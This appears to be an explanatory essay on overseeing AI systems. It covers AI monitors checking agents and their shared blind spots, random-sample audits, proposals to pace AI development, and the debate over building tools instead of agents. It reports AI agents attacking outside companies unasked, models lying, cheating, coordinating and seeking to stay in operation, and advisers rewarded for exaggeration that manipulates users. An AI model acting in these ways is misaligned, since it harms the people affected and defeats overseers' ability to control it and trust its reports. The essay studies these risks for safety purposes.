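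In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Even if he is right, people could know what each neuron responds to and still be far from knowing what billions of them will do together.

Interpretability is most useful for detecting differences between a model's internal representations and its statements to people, which is the part of the principal–agent problem that comes from hidden information. It can't replace checking the work. Even if a model's claim that a bridge design is safe matches its internal representations, the bridge could still fall down.

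### Machines that check machines

All these methods have machines help people check other machines, so people have to decide whether to trust the helpers. Shareholders already have this problem with auditors, whom they rely on because they can't check a company's accounts themselves. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, which gave it strong reasons not to upset its client. Shareholders learned this too late, after Enron collapsed the next year having hidden huge debts.

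*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test whether the monitors do what the companies say. Anthropic also has Claude assess the safety of its own conversations. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the 78% measures one AI system against another, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

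An overseer who uses a machine to check other machines also comes to depend on that machine. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and has one monitor watching them. If the monitor turns out to be faulty, switching it off means either stopping all the agents or leaving them unsupervised. The company may therefore keep using a monitor it no longer trusts.

This dependence is easier to accept if the checkers make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 1% of the time. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, both miss about 5.3% of harmful actions, and adding a third checker with the same blind spot reduces this only to about 5%. Shared blind spots seem to be common. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found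 that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a monitor from another supplier may therefore help less than it seems to.

A simple checker can end the chain. Lean's kernel doesn't have to become more capable when the system that writes the proofs does. People can trust the kernel because it is small enough to examine closely, and other programmers have written independent checkers for the same language. Ashby's law doesn't rule this out, because the kernel only has to accept or reject each step. Ordinary software has similar checks, such as a rule that no payment may exceed £500 without a second signature. But nobody knows how to write a small program that recognises good advice or a fair decision about a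 benefit claim.

For work like that, people can examine a random sample. If a fraction q of decisions is bad and a person examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one bad decision is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of a system's decisions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the system makes ten thousand decisions or ten million. A small team with enough time for each case can therefore find a common fault, even when people reviewing every decision would be too tired to notice it. But to have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one decision in a million, the team would have to examine about three million. Sampling also assumes that the team can recognise a bad decision, so somebody has to keep the skill to do the work.

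### Slowing down so that understanding can catch up

People could also slow AI development to gain time to understand each system before building the next. Wiener argued in 1960 that understanding should keep pace with performance, and some AI companies have begun to say something similar.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz defends preparing early, arguing that companies and governments can't arrange to cooperate at the last minute. OpenAI supported the statement and said that the world may at some point need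 to pace progress.

Companies need outside help partly because slowing down alone can put a company at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. A promise by one company to go slowly couldn't fix this, because the other would still gain more by racing, but a law that binds both could.

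Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the researchers who proposed debate, called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies without being asked to. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes that, with today's models to study, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

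In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and let governments limit the pace of development. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers unworkable and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits of the technology.

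The wait could fit well with oversight in stages, because it would give people time to test a new model before relying on it to build or check its successor. It also wouldn't disrupt work much, since engineers who depend on AI to write their code could keep using the older models in the meantime.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses the law to protect itself from competition. Anthropic could benefit, because a large company can more easily pay for audits, and a speed limit might help whoever is already ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a wait would be useless. A second objection is that a law in one country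 doesn't bind developers elsewhere. Amodei accepts that checking whether authoritarian governments comply would be difficult, and his plan for international coordination depends on such checks.

The wait may also be too short. If companies would otherwise produce a new generation of systems every six months, a 75-day wait would give overseers about 40% more time with each one. That would be enough if each generation took 40% more work to understand than the last, but not if it took twice as much. Nobody has a good measure of how fast that work is growing. Under Amodei's plan, companies would also keep building increasingly independent agents, though more slowly.

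## Would it help to build only tools and not agents?

In his 1960 article, Wiener compared the control of intelligent machines to slavery. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because a slaveholder wants his slave to be both clever and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated the Roman's actions instead of obeying his wishes. He expected machines to come closer to the dominance Butler had predicted as they became more capable.

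Wiener's argument about speed doesn't require a machine to have aims, since a bottle factory can ruin its owner without any. But the comparison with the Greek slave assumes that intelligence brings aims of its own, and the slave's aims didn't come from his intelligence. He presumably wanted his freedom, as a less clever slave would have. Bruiger (2018) argues in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that only organisms, which maintain and reproduce themselves, have priorities of their own, while a tool expresses those of its makers. But he doubts that a tool could have all the abilities people want from advanced AI without being autonomous, so his view ends up close to Wiener's.

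The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic. Many writers on AI risk accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. They usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could pursue a terrible goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler points out that a highly intelligent machine could equally well have a small goal that ends when the job is done.

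Today's AI models often behave as if they had aims. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes this to how companies train them. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, and trial-and-error training then rewards them for getting results. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a model may come to act as if it sought both, even if nobody rewarded either directly. If Bengio is right, the aims come from the training and not from intelligence itself, and developers could avoid them by training models differently.

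### Three designs

In the broad sense, an agent is also a tool, because people make it to serve a purpose. Those who propose building tools instead of agents use "tool" more narrowly, to mean a system that provides information and leaves the action to people.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the best-known version of the proposal while helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In his description, tools and agents both use a fixed set of data D to calculate which action A would most increase some quantity P. The tool then describes A, its likely effects and other good options, while the agent carries out A. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. Karnofsky thought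 that even a tool far more intelligent than people would have no reason to trick them, because it is instructed to report on A, not to increase P.

Drexler's proposal is less strict. He imagines many separate services, each with a bounded task. A translation service takes in text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. Translating well may require a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but not a long-term plan. People can combine services for larger jobs. In engineering, one service could discuss what a client wants, another could turn the request into a technical specification, and others could generate designs and test them in simulation. People would then choose which design to build. Drexler also allows some services to act by themselves, as a self-driving car does, if their tasks are limited.

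Drexler applies the same approach to curing cancer, a standard example of a dangerous goal. A single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler would divide the work among systems that model cells, plan experiments, compare proposals and so on. None of these systems would have "cure cancer" as its goal, and doctors, patients and regulators would keep making the decisions they make now.

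In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. It takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another weighs them to estimate the probability. The person who asked decides what to do with the estimate. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits action to reporting probabilities, and tries to remove goals.

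To keep the system from imitating people, developers would label most text as something a person said, not as a fact. If a politician writes that he never took a bribe, the system learns only that he wrote this and has to estimate separately whether it is true.

### Could training produce hidden aims anyway?

A system that only reports probabilities could still do harm if it chose them to influence events. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a system. Their main rule is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after its release. They then prove, under certain assumptions, that

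chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that training might start from can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

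Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require very large errors or many coordinated ones. Suppose a plot would succeed only if the predictor wrongly called 20 steps safe, and each error had a 10% chance of happening by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small because, under their rule, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

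Nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't supply a finished method, so the theorem mainly shows what developers would have to establish. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse the predictor, or agents that people build on top of it.

### Advice that nobody can judge

*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of asking a tool to prevent human suffering. The tool returns two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas anyone who reads the tool's list can reject that plan. But the list helps only if people can see what is wrong with a plan.

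In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that people often couldn't check a tool's advice. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to check whether the protein will fold as promised. The advice would then be as hard to judge as an agent's action, and they would have to take it on faith.

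This is too pessimistic about the protein. Researchers could make and test it, first in cells and eventually in patients, without understanding the machine's calculation. But a government can't run a trial of a war plan or a forty-year pension reform.

Requiring an understandable plan creates another problem, because the program would have to predict how people will react to different explanations and choose between them. If its designers score explanations by their results, a false explanation that gets a good result scores higher than a true one that people ignore. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that a programmer who tries to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics runs into much the same difficulties as someone building an agent.

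Drexler's partial answer is to score advice only by what would happen if people took it. An adviser scored on actual results can raise its score by getting more people to accept its advice. Suppose an operation adds ten years to a patient's life, and 40% of patients accept it after an honest account of the risks, but 80% after a rosy one. The honest account scores an average of 4 years per patient and the rosy one 8, so training on results favours exaggeration. If designers score only the benefit of accepting, both accounts score 10, so exaggeration doesn't raise the score.

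Building only tools removes one reason for a machine to manipulate people, but companies may still have reasons to manipulate them. Drexler warns that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most appealing rather than the most useful, as already happens with news. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found that users gave above-average ratings to some conversations that seemed to leave them with false beliefs.

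### Why tools tend to become agents

"Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that agents will outperform tools and displace them. One reason is that people are slow and expensive. A trading firm whose program waits for a person to approve each order will lose to a firm whose program trades by itself.

His other reason is that the ability to act also makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop. Suppose a fault lies somewhere in a process of 1,000 steps, and testing any step shows whether the fault comes before or after it. A program that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the possibilities each time and find the fault in about ten tests, whereas ten tests chosen in advance would narrow it down only to about 90 steps. A tool of Karnofsky's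 kind could match the agent by suggesting one test at a time, but somebody would have to carry out each test and report back. If each round took an hour, the search would take about ten hours, while an agent could finish it in seconds.

It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. In Karnofsky's description, the two differ only in the last step. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have another program act on the answers. Companies have done something similar with language models, which at first only produced text. A model becomes an agent when a program runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it.

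Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also expected tools to be the default, because nearly all the software he knew of could work as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that most software already acts without a user's approval, as when a computer rearranges its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

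Drexler expected competition to push people to use agents for only some decisions. Missile defence and fast trading reward speed, so people would hand them over to agents. Long-term strategy allows time to think, and a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He therefore expected senior leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves.

### What had happened by 2026

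Gwern's forecast has done well so far, especially in software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Within OpenAI, nearly everyone used Codex, and it had largely replaced ChatGPT for business purposes. This is close to a direct test of agent against tool, since staff had both. But OpenAI makes Codex, and the paper reports lower and less even adoption elsewhere.

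*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a similar difference between organisations in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Agents have therefore displaced tools in some places and not in others. Their success does not show that it was unavoidable, because no major government had tried to prevent it.

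Drexler's forecast is harder to assess. Codex users still choose the tasks, which fits his view that people will keep the larger decisions. But they are handing over larger tasks. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Someone who hands over a full day's work makes one decision instead of the dozens she might once have made, some of which may have mattered. More than a tenth of users also ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

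Even Scientist AI is now meant to be used alongside agents. *Be Giant's How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to develop an alternative to the leading companies' AI. It describes the system as a guardrail for other AI. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio and colleagues had included this use in their 2025 proposal because they expected companies to build agents anyway. Used this way, Scientist AI could make agents safer, but it would no longer be an alternative to building them.

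### Depending on a machine with no aims

People can come to depend on a tool as deeply as on an agent. A driver who always follows Google Maps keeps her driving skills because she still does the driving, but she may never learn to find her own way. Much of the evidence about lost skills and outages comes from systems that only gave information, such as the chatbot in the Turkish school trial and the one that investors lost access to during the 2023 outages.

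*Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Many of them could probably manage without it, though.

If people can't judge a tool's advice, leaving the action to them adds little protection. Suppose a manager receives 1,000 recommendations, ten of them harmful, and can't tell which. If she follows them all, the result is the same as if an agent had acted. If she rejects 2% at random, she will on average block 0.2 harmful recommendations and 19.8 good ones. If she can recognise half of the harmful ones, she blocks five. The protection therefore depends on her ability to recognise harmful recommendations, which may fade as she relies on the tool. It also depends on her paying attention, and people who approve agents' actions often stop doing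 so.

The Roman in Wiener's example could be in the same position even if the Greek had no wishes of his own. He might sign every letter himself and still be unable to run his estate without the Greek who drafted them. The drafts might not be neutral either. If Bruiger is right that a tool expresses its makers' priorities, a company that supplies advice to millions of people could influence what they do even if its machine has no aims.

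### What the proposal would prevent

Building only tools would most reduce the risks that come from machines acting on their own. A system that could only return a list of options could not have attacked outside companies as agents did in 2026, because those agents could run commands on a network. It also could not physically interfere with its own off switch, though bad advice might still persuade someone to leave it on. People would have time to get a second opinion before doing anything irreversible, which would help even if they accepted most of the advice.

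The risk of deliberate misuse would remain. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon or write propaganda suited to each voter. They suggest having another copy of the system block dangerous answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. Honest mistakes would also remain, and stopping a tool could become as disruptive as stopping an agent.

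People could use agents where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as on a copy of a company's files, and use only tools for decisions about weapons or power grids. Any such rule would be hard to enforce, because a company could gain an advantage by letting its system act, and turning a tool into an agent might take only a few lines of code.
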